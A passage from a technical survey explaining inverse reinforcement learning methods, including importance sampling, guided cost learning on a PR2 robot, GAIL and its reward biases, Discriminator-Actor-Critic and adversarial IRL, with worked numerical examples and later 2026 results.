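Lowering the cost of the demonstrations lowers $L$, but lowering the cost of any trajectory raises $\log Z$, so the program has to give the demonstrations a low cost relative to the alternatives. The partition function $Z$ sums over all the alternatives. An arm with seven joints that receives 20 commands a second for five seconds can follow any list of 700 torques, and no program can add up the terms for all of those lists.

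*Importance sampling* estimates the sum from a few trajectories. The program draws $M$ trajectories from some distribution $q$ that it can sample from, and computes

$$Z\approx\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Dividing by $q$ corrects for the fact that $q$ picks some trajectories more often than others.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible trajectories, 10 good ones with cost 0 and 990 bad ones with cost 10. Then $Z=10+990\,e^{-10}\approx10.045$. If $q$ picks uniformly, each good sample adds a term of 1,000 to the average and each bad one adds about 0.045. Twenty samples miss all the good trajectories 82 per cent of the time, and the estimate of $Z$ is then more than 200 times too small. If exactly one sample is good, the estimate is about 50, or five times too large. If $q$ instead puts half its probability on the good trajectories, each good sample adds a term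 of 20 and each bad one adds about 0.09. Twenty samples with 8 to 12 good ones then give an estimate between about 8 and 12.

In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)*, Shkurti warns that the problem gets worse in high dimensions, where a single sample can dominate the estimate. The ideal $q$ is proportional to $e^{-c_\theta(\tau)}$, because every sample then contributes exactly $Z$. But sampling from that distribution requires a near-optimal policy for the current cost, and the distribution changes whenever the cost does.

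### Methods with fixed samples

In *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011) collected their samples once, with a fixed policy. Their method searches for the distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature totals while staying as close as possible to the behaviour of a baseline policy. Because the baseline policy and the sampling policy act in the same world, the transition probabilities in the importance weights cancel, leaving only the policies' action probabilities. The method therefore doesn't require a model of the dynamics.

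Boularias and colleagues tested it on ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. They supplied 10 human demonstrations and 290 features, including one for whether the ball was in the cup. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, they learned a reward and used it to train a policy that always caught the ball. The policy search was easier because it started from recorded human movements, which the researchers had altered slightly so that the ball missed.

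*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) describes path integral IRL, which takes its samples from near the demonstrations. The method assumes only that each demonstration is better than similar trajectories. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *inverse optimal control* page describes its use in choosing among the many arm postures that put a hand in the same place and in planning grasping motions.

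If the fixed samples miss a region, they can't reveal errors in the cost function there. Suppose the current cost function assigns too low a cost to hovering above the dish rack. If no sample hovers, the estimate of $Z$ doesn't reflect the error, so it goes uncorrected. More samples from the same distribution are unlikely to help. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) added the best trajectory for the current cost to the samples in every round. This would expose the hovering, but finding that trajectory means solving a control problem each time.

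### Revising the cost during policy training

Finn and colleagues reversed the usual nesting of the loops. Their algorithm trains one policy and revises the cost a little at each step of that training:

1. Start with a random controller, or with one that roughly follows the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller on the robot to collect a few trajectories (five per round in the simulated tests).
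3. Add them to the trajectories from all earlier rounds.
4. Update the cost function, using the demonstrations and the whole collection.
5. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, using the latest trajectories, and return to step 2.

The algorithm uses the same trajectories to improve the policy and estimate $Z$, so the cost update needs no extra runs. It returns both a cost function and a controller.

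The update in step 4 follows the gradient

$$\nabla L=\frac1N\sum_i\nabla c_\theta(\tau_i)-\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\nabla c_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

It lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the robot's own attempts, especially those that look good under the current cost. If hovering looks cheap, the controller starts to hover, the new trajectories get large weights, and the next update makes hovering expensive. (A policy and a cost function that train against each other in this way are closely related to generative adversarial networks.)

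The collection comes from many successive controllers, so $q$ is the average of their distributions. Finn and colleagues update the cost on small random batches of samples, and found they had to add demonstrations to each batch. Otherwise the program could lower the cost of the demonstrations indefinitely without affecting its estimate of $Z$, and in practice it often did. Nobody knows the distribution that produced the demonstrations, so the program approximates it with a Gaussian.

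Step 5 uses a method that Levine and Abbeel published in 2014. It fits a separate linear model of the dynamics to each time step and computes the best controller for those models. The models are accurate only near the motions the robot has just tried, so the method limits how far the controller can change in one round. This limit also keeps the controller from optimizing too far for a poor early estimate of the cost. The objective includes a bonus for randomness, which spreads the controller's trajectories out towards the ideal sampling distribution.

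Finn and colleagues tested these parts on a simulated point mass with a known distribution of demonstrations. The full algorithm came close to the mean and spread of the true trajectories. It overestimated the spread without importance weights, and the spread shrank to zero without the bonus for randomness.

### The cost network and its regularisers

To avoid designing features, Finn and colleagues used a neural network that computes features $y_t$ from the robot's state $x_t$. The cost of a time step with torques $u_t$ is

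$$c_\theta(x_t,u_t)=\lVert Ay_t+b\rVert^2+w_u\lVert u_t\rVert^2$$

The program learns $A$, $b$ and the network, while the weight $w_u$ on effort is fixed. The network initially passes its input through unchanged, so training begins with a simple cost.

In the simulated tests, the networks had between 3,000 and 16,000 parameters. A few dozen demonstrations can't determine that many, so the old ambiguity of rewards returns in a severe form. Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost falls or rises along a trajectory:

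$$g_{\text{lcr}}=\sum_t\big[(c_{t+1}-c_t)-(c_t-c_{t-1})\big]^2$$

Costs of 10, 8, 6, 4 incur no penalty, while 10, 9, 3, 2 incur $(-5)^2+5^2=50$. The other penalty is meant to make the cost fall steadily along each demonstration:

$$g_{\text{mono}}=\sum_t\big[\max(0,\;c_t-c_{t-1}-1)\big]^2$$

In this form, it has no effect unless the cost rises by more than 1 in a single step, so it is looser than the "strictly monotonic" decrease the paper describes. It suits tasks that consist of reaching a goal, such as putting a plate in a slot. It would be less suited to motorway driving, where a good driver keeps doing the same thing.

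In simulated reaching and peg insertion, removing the first penalty made the results significantly worse in every setting, and the peg no longer went into the hole. The monotonic penalty helped in three of the four settings.

### Navigation, reaching and a peg in a hole

The simulated tasks were steering a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-joint arm, and pushing a peg into a hole 10 centimetres deep with a seven-joint arm. The demonstrations came from policies trained on a known cost function. The main text gives 20 to 32 demonstrations per task, but the appendix lists 40 for the point-steering task.

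Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL, after extending both to neural-network costs. They tested each method from four new starting conditions. Guided cost learning generally did better, and the older methods mostly didn't improve with more samples.

### Plates and almonds

Finn and colleagues ran the physical tests on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and controlled the torques of one arm directly. In the dish task, people guided the arm to nine positions along a 43-centimetre rack, and the robot then had to learn a tenth. An attempt succeeded if the plate ended up unbroken in the correct slot.

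In the other task, the robot poured 15 almonds from one cup into another. Each of the 30 demonstrations had the target cup in a different place within a rectangle of 28 by 13 centimetres. The robot could locate the cup only through visual features that a separate network had learned from camera images. The pouring percentages are the share of almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged over two test positions.

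| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained alongside the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, linear | 0% | 0% | – |

The linear cost used the same formula without the network, so it could combine only the raw inputs. It failed completely, which supports the case for learning the features.

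The algorithm also needed few environment steps. The dish task took 90 attempts of five seconds each, or seven and a half minutes of motion. Pouring took 75 attempts for one cup position and 130 for the other. These figures exclude the attempts needed to train a new policy on the learned cost function.

### What the 34 per cent means

The policy that poured 84.7 per cent of the almonds into the cup had practised at the test position while the program was still revising the cost. That result shows that the robot can learn a new version of the task from demonstrations and some practice. The 34 per cent result tests whether the reward transfers, because Finn and colleagues kept the finished cost and trained a new policy on it. That policy got about five of the 15 almonds into the cup.

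This result weakens the argument that a reward still works after changes that make a policy fail. The change was also mild, since only the cup moved and the arm and almonds stayed the same. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests that learned rewards could generalise even across different robots, which is a much larger change.

Finn and colleagues explain that the learned cost is valid only locally. The demonstrations cover few of the ways a task can vary, and the samples come from states the controller visited. A new policy can reach states that neither covers, where the network's output is close to arbitrary. When the cost and the policy train together, the program can correct these errors as the robot encounters them.

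The dish cost, by contrast, transferred perfectly. One likely reason is that its inputs were the gripper's position and velocity *relative to the target slot*. Moving the slot barely changes these inputs, so the designers had already solved much of the transfer problem by choosing those coordinates. Pouring was also harder in other ways, so this comparison alone can't show that the coordinates explain the difference.

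For the hardest tasks, Finn and colleagues recommend keeping the policy and discarding the cost function. They also suggest training on a series of new versions of the task until the cost works in more situations. None of the earlier sample-based methods they compared against learned a cost valid across the whole task either.

### Learned rewards on physical robots in 2026

Ten years later, learning a reward on a physical robot is still unusual. *RoboReward (2026)* reviews earlier reinforcement learning on real robots and finds that it relied either on people to judge the robot's attempts or on hand-written rewards.

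Maximum entropy IRL is practical in the field when planning takes little computation. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) uses it to learn cost maps for off-road vehicles from recorded drives. For each 50-metre stretch, a planner with a simple model of the vehicle finds a good path on the current map. The program then adjusts the map wherever the planned path differs from the driver's. The full system made up to 80 per cent fewer navigation errors in hardware tests, but Triest and colleagues attribute that figure to filling in unseen terrain and estimating risk, so it doesn't measure the benefit of IRL.

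Most IRL methods needed thousands of attempts to train a robot arm. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) taught an arm to pick up an object and place it elsewhere with less than 40 minutes of training. Their learner starts with untrained networks and receives only recorded observations of the task, without the demonstrator's actions. It learns a model of the dynamics during training and uses the model to plan under the current reward.

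The robot succeeded in 82 per cent of trials at its best checkpoint and 68 per cent at its last. Behavioural cloning reached 12 per cent, and a reinforcement learning method with both rewards and demonstrations reached 0 per cent in the same time. Without the planner, the best result fell to 16 per cent. When Han and colleagues reversed the direction of the task, the robot succeeded in 94 per cent of trials starting from the earlier networks and 53 per cent starting from scratch. But they carried over every network and kept training the reward, so this doesn't show that the reward transfers by itself.

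Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a closer counterpart to the 34 per cent in *Beyond Pixels*. They used five demonstrations to learn a reward for opening a box, kept it unchanged, and trained new policies on it for 30 minutes each. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the box shifted by 10 centimetres in each direction, 15 of 20 with the camera turned by almost 45 degrees, and 18 and 17 of 20 with two unfamiliar boxes. Policies trained only on a signal for success never succeeded under these conditions.

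This transfer relied on a lot of built-in structure. A tracker follows points on the gripper and the box in coordinates centred on the object, much like the relative positions in the dish task. A language model writes the reward as a short program, and the demonstrations are used to select the program and tune its constants. The resulting score is added to the success signal as a shaping term. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network in simulation, the correlation between the reward's ranking of attempts and the true ranking fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

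Basing a reward on touch is another way to make it independent of position. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward on readings from sensors in a robot's fingertips, with the object always in one place, then used it to train policies for objects in other places. Adding it to the task's own reward raised success at picking up a cube from 37 to 97 per cent. The method needs failed demonstrations as well as successful ones.

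The robot's own attempts gave guided cost learning a steady supply of bad behaviour to learn from. Current reward models, by contrast, learn mostly from successes and artificial failures, and making the models larger doesn't fix the resulting gaps, according to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era (2026)*. In a pouring example from *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026), a large general-purpose reward model gave a failed attempt 0.77 out of 1 because the cup had moved in the right way, while a human rater gave it 0.4. In a cup-stacking task, training on the same model's scores reduced a robot's success rate from 45 to 5 per cent.

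Thiruvenkadam and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on five to ten labelled attempts per task, most of them failures. When robots were trained on its scores and a human judgement of each attempt, their average success rate across three tasks rose from 40 per cent to between 60 and 73 per cent. Another approach is to keep revising the reward while the policy learns, as guided cost learning did. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved success rates on real robots by 20 to 26 per cent, with a reward learned from the robot's own successes and failures instead of an expert's demonstrations.

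## Generative adversarial imitation learning: copying behaviour without keeping a reward

For their hardest robot tasks, Finn and colleagues recommended keeping the policy and discarding the learned cost function. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants to act like the expert should learn a cost function first. Fitting one can take a lot of computation, and the learner still has to work out how to act. Researchers often judged IRL algorithms by the policies they produced anyway. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, trains a policy directly against a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's.

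### Inverse reinforcement learning as a matching problem

The argument relies on the occupancy measure from Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear program. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure behave identically in every state they reach. A policy's expected total cost under a cost function $c$ is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$.

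In its maximum causal entropy form, IRL looks for a cost function that is low for the expert and high for every other policy:

$$\max_c\;\Big[\min_\pi\Big(\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi c-H(\pi)\Big)-\sum_{s,a}\rho_E c-\psi(c)\Big]$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy, $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure, and $\psi$ is a *regulariser*, a penalty on cost functions the designer wants to discourage. Minimising over policies is the forward problem.

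Now suppose someone solves this problem and then runs reinforcement learning on the cost function it produces. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy comes out. If $\psi$ is convex, the maximum and the minimum can change places. For a fixed policy, the largest value that any cost function can give is then

$$\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)=\max_c\;\sum_{s,a}(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)\,c-\psi(c)$$

which measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the expert's. The final policy is therefore

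$$\mathrm{RL}\big(\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)\big)=\arg\min_\pi\;\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)-H(\pi)$$

The right-hand side contains no cost function. Running IRL and then reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy that visits states and actions about as often as the expert does and is otherwise as random as possible. The regulariser only determines how the difference between the policy's visit frequencies and the expert's is measured.

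Without a regulariser, the policy has to match the expert exactly:

$$\min_\rho\;-H(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\rho(s,a)=\rho_E(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s,a$$

Every constraint in such a problem has a multiplier, also called a *dual variable*, and here the multipliers are the costs $c(s,a)$. The classic IRL loop is a standard procedure called *dual ascent*. It fixes the costs, finds the best policy under them, then raises the cost of whatever the policy does more often than the expert and lowers the cost of whatever it does less often. In the two-state world from the section on ambiguity, the expert spends a discounted total of 1 step in state 1 and 9 in state 2. If the best policy under the current costs spends 4 and 6, the cost of state 1 goes up by 3 times the step size and the cost of state 2 goes down by the same amount. Dual ascent works well when the best policy for given costs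 is quick to find, but in IRL finding it means solving a complete reinforcement learning problem each time.

Exact matching doesn't work in practice because a few recorded trajectories leave almost every state-action pair in a large task with a count of zero, and the learner would have to avoid everything the expert wasn't recorded doing. Even a perfect match leaves the policy undetermined in states the expert never visits. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that this can make the policy highly exploitable when several strategic agents interact. At the other extreme, a regulariser that restricts the reward to weighted sums of chosen features gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching as a special case. This scales to large tasks, but the learner may fail to imitate the expert if the features miss something relevant.

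### A classifier in place of a cost function

Ho and Ermon based their compromise on *generative adversarial networks*, an image-generation method that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One neural network, the generator, produces artificial images. A second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs, while the generator trains to fool it. Once the discriminator can do no better than guess, the artificial images have the same distribution as the real ones.

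Ho and Ermon found a regulariser that turns IRL into this game. It allows only negative costs, and for each state-action pair in the expert's data it charges a penalty of

$$g(c)=-c-\log(1-e^{c})$$

The penalty grows without limit as the cost of an expert's action approaches zero, the highest cost allowed. To see where the formula comes from, write the cost as $c=\log D$, with $D$ between 0 and 1. The penalty becomes $-\log D-\log(1-D)$, and substituting it into the definition of $\psi^*$ gives

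$$\sum_{s,a}(\rho_\pi-\rho_E)\log D-\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\big(-\log D-\log(1-D)\big)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi\log D+\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\log(1-D)$$

The right-hand side is the usual training objective for a classifier that outputs $D(s,a)$, the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert. Finding the best cost function now means training this classifier, called the discriminator.

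For a given policy, the best possible discriminator outputs $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$. If we scale both occupancy measures to add up to 1 and put this answer back into the objective, the result is, up to a constant, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$D_{JS}=\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\Vert\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E\,\Vert\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$. The divergence is zero only when the two occupancy measures are equal, so a learner that brings it to zero has copied the expert completely, whatever features a designer chooses. The divergence also stays finite when the learner does something that isn't in the expert's data, so the learner can deviate somewhat.

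The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, raising $D$ on the learner's pairs and lowering it on the expert's.
3. Take one step on the policy, using $\log D$ as the cost.

For the third step, Ho and Ermon used *trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The objective can include an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda$, but they set $\lambda$ to zero in all but one task. As they point out, guided cost learning also alternates between improving the policy and fitting a cost, although its derivation is completely different. GAIL does this without modelling the dynamics or estimating a partition function.

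### The reward in numbers

In Ho and Ermon's convention, $D$ is high for behaviour that looks like the learner's. The policy minimises the cost $\log D$, so its reward is $-\log D$. (Many later papers let $D$ be the probability that a pair came from the *expert*, which turns the same reward into $-\log(1-D)$.)

| Probability that the pair is the learner's | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
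| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |

Early in training, the learner imitates the expert poorly and the discriminator can become very confident. If it gives almost all of the learner's actions a probability above 0.99 of being the learner's, the rewards for those actions lie between 0 and 0.01, so a slightly better attempt earns barely more than a bad one. An occasional action that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's earns hundreds of times more.

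If training succeeds, the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and every action receives a reward of 0.69, whether it is sensible or not. The final discriminator therefore contains no information about the task and cannot be used to train a second learner to behave like the expert. Recovering a reusable reward from a discriminator requires a special architecture.

### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. For each task, they used TRPO to train an expert on a known cost function, recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each, and hid the cost function from the learners. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two apprenticeship methods that used the classic linear cost functions, one based on Abbeel and Ng's work and one on Syed and Schapire's. All the policies had the same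 network architecture, and the apprenticeship methods got as many environment steps as GAIL.

The table gives average scores for the smallest dataset in each of the six harder tasks, where higher is better. The apprenticeship column shows whichever of the two methods did better.

| Task and number of trajectories | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | Apprenticeship | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
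| HalfCheetah, 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper, 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Walker, 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant, 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Reacher, 4 | −43 | −4 | −11 | – | −67 |

GAIL reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance on nearly every task with nearly every amount of data. On the humanoid it matched the expert with every dataset, while cloning stayed below 60 per cent even with 240 trajectories. The apprenticeship methods did as well as GAIL on the hopper and about as well on the walker with four trajectories, but on the ant they did worse than random actions.

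Cloning did best on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With four trajectories, GAIL's average was worse than a random policy's. A small entropy bonus raised it from −67 to −32, still far behind cloning. With 18 trajectories, cloning scored −4.8 and GAIL scored between −5.0 and −8.3, depending on the bonus. On the three easiest tasks, Ho and Ermon's table shows several ties on the cart and pole and a slight lead for feature matching on the mountain car with most datasets, although they write that GAIL always beat the other methods on these tasks.

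The tests also put cloning at a disadvantage. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) explains that Ho and Ermon kept only every twentieth step of the expert's trajectories to make the tasks harder. With complete trajectories, cloning is competitive with GAIL.

### The price in environment steps

Most of the harder tasks took 25 million environment steps (500 rounds of 50,000), and the humanoid took 75 million. At ten decisions a second, 25 million steps would take a real robot 29 days. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL needs few demonstrations but many environment steps, about as many as TRPO needed to train the expert from the true reward.

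Imitating the expert with GAIL takes about as much work as solving one forward problem, whereas Abbeel and Ng solved 30 for each driving style. GAIL avoids solving the forward problem repeatedly in an inner loop, but solving it even once can be impractical outside a simulator. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that guided cost learning needs fewer steps in tasks where its simple models of the dynamics are good enough.

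### Rewards for staying alive

The reward $-\log D$ is never negative, so every additional step adds to the total. Kostrikov and colleagues noticed that this favours long episodes regardless of what the expert does.

They illustrate the problem with a task that has states 1 and 2 and a goal, where the episode ends at the goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's actions and half of the learner's, so the best discriminator gives it a probability of 1/2 and it earns 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's actions but only a quarter of the learner's. Its probability is 1/3 and it earns 1.10. The move back to state 1 gives the learner away and earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.99$, the two routes are worth

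$$\begin{aligned}\text{expert's route:}&\quad 0.69+0.99\times1.10\approx1.78\\\text{learner's loop:}&\quad 0.69+0+0.98\times0.69+0.97\times1.10\approx2.44\end{aligned}$$

The detour pays better than the expert's own route, so the learner has no reason to drop it.

In other tasks the bias helps, which makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. A simulated hopper's episode ends when it falls over, so a reward for every step rewards staying upright. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the learner got no information from the demonstrations. The learner still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning.

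Other formulas have the opposite problem. If $D_E=1-D$ is the probability that a pair came from the expert, the reward $\log D_E$ is never positive, so a learner can avoid further negative rewards by ending the episode early. The difference $\log D_E-\log D$ can take either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner, so it can also encourage the learner to end episodes early.

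The fix is to stop treating the end of an episode as worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues add an *absorbing state* that the learner enters when the episode ends and never leaves. This state appears in both the expert's data and the learner's, and the discriminator learns a reward for it like any other. If the expert finishes quickly, finishing becomes attractive. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another, using 600 demonstrations people recorded in virtual reality. With GAIL's reward, the learner failed completely without an absorbing state and learned the tasks quickly with one.

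### Reusing old attempts

Discriminator-Actor-Critic also reduced the number of environment steps needed for training. TRPO uses each batch of experience for one update and then discards it. Discriminator-Actor-Critic instead keeps every step in a *replay buffer* and trains both the policy and the discriminator on random samples from it. Reinforcement learning methods that can learn from old data are called *off-policy*.

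The buffer contains behaviour from all earlier policies, so the discriminator no longer compares the expert with the current learner. In theory, importance weights would correct for this, as they did in guided cost learning. Kostrikov and colleagues left them out because they are hard to estimate and can make updates noisy. They found that the algorithm worked well without them. They also added a *gradient penalty*, which stops the discriminator's output from changing too abruptly between similar inputs.

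On average, the new algorithm needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL, and it was ahead in every task after the first million steps. A million steps would still take more than a day of continuous movement for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

### Half a million trained agents

By 2021 researchers had proposed so many modifications that it was unclear which ones mattered. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks, varying the choices at random.

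They confirmed both of the repairs above. Off-policy methods needed far fewer steps than PPO, a successor to TRPO that mostly discards old data. In tasks where episodes can end early, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the alternatives when there was no absorbing state. Its advantage disappeared once they added one, which suggests that much of the learning came from the bias towards long episodes rather than from imitation.

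Rescaling the observations often had a larger effect than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, but it helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Ordinary ways to prevent a classifier from overfitting, such as dropout, worked nearly as well as techniques designed for adversarial training, and the four easiest tasks hardly needed any regularisation. Without a strong regulariser, the discriminator did best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, which keeps it from becoming too accurate early in training.

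Most researchers test imitation methods on demonstrations from another trained program, as Ho and Ermon did. The most worrying result is that Orsini and colleagues got a different ranking of methods when they used human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail. GAIL's reward formula worked best, smaller discriminators did better, and it helped to hide the expert's actions from the discriminator and show it only the states. People pause to think, and they took varying amounts of time over the tasks, whereas the learner always had exactly 200 steps. The learner may therefore have been unable to match them exactly, and a discriminator can use such differences to tell the two apart. Two tasks are too few to settle which choices suit human data, but they cast doubt on rankings from synthetic data alone.

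### Unstable training

Adversarial training is hard to keep in balance. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes two common failures. The discriminator can become overconfident early in training, when the learner's behaviour is still far from the expert's. In *mode collapse*, the learner settles on a few movements that reliably fool the discriminator and ignores the rest of the demonstrated behaviour. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) tuned a range of algorithms under the same conditions in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* and recommended considering non-adversarial methods first.

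Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, traced part of the instability to GAIL's reward formula. Let $x$ be the logarithm of how much more often the expert does something than the learner does. GAIL's reward is then $\log(1+e^x)$. Chirra and colleagues found that values near −2 are typical of almost random behaviour, yet GAIL still pays 0.13 there, which is 18 per cent of what it pays for a perfect match. They had a language model propose and recombine 200 reward formulas, trained a policy with each on a small version of the game Space Invaders, and kept the best:

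$$r(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)\,\big(\tanh(x)+1\big)$$

At $x=-2$, this formula gives less than 1 per cent of the reward it gives for a match. It raised the score by 12.5 per cent over GAIL in that game and generally did better than the older formulas in tasks outside the search. However, it has no theoretical guarantees, and it beat GAIL with only three of five ways of regularising the discriminator. Its reward is also never negative, so it keeps the bias towards long episodes unless someone corrects for it.

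### Starting from a cloned policy

Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn much faster if it started from a policy trained by behavioural cloning. Orsini and colleagues tried this, but the cloned policy soon deteriorated and there was very little gain overall.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain why adversarial training can undo the benefit of starting from a cloned policy. They split the learner's shortfall into several parts, one of which depends on the starting policy and another on the starting reward. Cloning shrinks the first part, but the discriminator still starts out random, so its rewards are meaningless and pull the policy away from the expert.

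Their remedy is to start with a sensible reward as well, which they take from the cloned policy. For a maximum causal entropy expert, the logarithm of each action's probability equals the true reward plus a shaping term, as in Cao and colleagues' formula, so using it as the reward ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. The logarithm of the cloned policy's probabilities estimates this reward and requires no extra training. On eight simulated control tasks, starting from both the cloned policy and this reward led to faster and steadier learning than standard adversarial imitation, while starting from the policy alone made little difference. The proof covers only tasks with few enough states to list, and each experiment used three random seeds.

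Most theoretical guarantees for adversarial imitation in large problems require four times as much data to halve the error. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that twice as much is enough, both in demonstrations and in trial runs, if the algorithm penalises large rewards and keeps the policy close to a reference policy. Their error measure includes those penalties, so the result doesn't guarantee that the imitation error alone falls as fast.

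### From simulated runners to large robot models

Later work has used the same adversarial game to train much larger models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it to train one language model to imitate another. In robotics, *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The expert was a stronger version of the same model, and the learner had only a fixed set of the expert's recorded joint positions to imitate. In a simulated task of picking up and placing objects, the share of trials in which the learner succeeded at some point rose from 26.2 to 76.6 per cent.

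GAIL's original method had failed on this task. The discriminator, which saw both states and actions, reached 99.8 per cent accuracy within a few steps, and the policy didn't improve. Zhu and Wang then weakened the discriminator, showed it only joint positions and changed the reward formula, but success stayed at about 26 per cent. It rose to 68.8 per cent only in a run with a higher learning rate for the policy. The runs differed in several ways, so they don't isolate the cause, but they show that fixing the discriminator isn't enough.

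A competing method that could look up the expert's probability for every action reached 81.6 per cent with a fifth as many trial runs. The learner didn't have that access, so it needed more trial runs of its own, much as GAIL did in 2016.

The missing reward also has a practical drawback. Developers of walking robots often use *adversarial motion priors*, in which a GAIL-style discriminator rewards natural-looking movement and a separate hand-written reward defines the task. *FMP* (2026) points out that the discriminator is trained together with one particular policy, so developers have to retrain it for every new policy and keep all the recorded movements available. Some recent methods instead train a model of natural movement once, freeze it, and use its scores as a reward for many tasks.

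## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: recovering a reusable reward

When GAIL succeeds, its discriminator outputs one half for every state and action, so it can't train a second learner. Stopping the training earlier doesn't help. Until the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's output depends on how often each of them visits a state and action, and those frequencies depend on the environment's dynamics. Rawat and Rust point out that a reward taken from such a discriminator therefore depends on the dynamics of the training environment, and that policies trained on it fail in new environments. Economists can't use such a reward to predict how people would respond to a new tax.

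Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proposed a discriminator whose cost function still means something at the end of training. Their method relies on a number that image generators usually can't provide. Nobody can easily compute how likely an image generator is to produce one particular picture. A policy, however, consists of probabilities, so a program can compute the density $q(\tau)$ with which the learner produces a trajectory $\tau$. (The unknown transition probabilities cancel, as they do in relative entropy IRL.)

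### Putting the policy inside the discriminator

If the expert produces trajectories with density $p(\tau)$, the best possible discriminator outputs $p/(p+q)$. GAIL's network has to learn this whole fraction, which changes whenever the learner does. Finn and colleagues insert the known $q$ and replace $p$ with the maximum entropy model:

$$D(\tau)=\frac{\frac1Z e^{-c(\tau)}}{\frac1Z e^{-c(\tau)}+q(\tau)}$$

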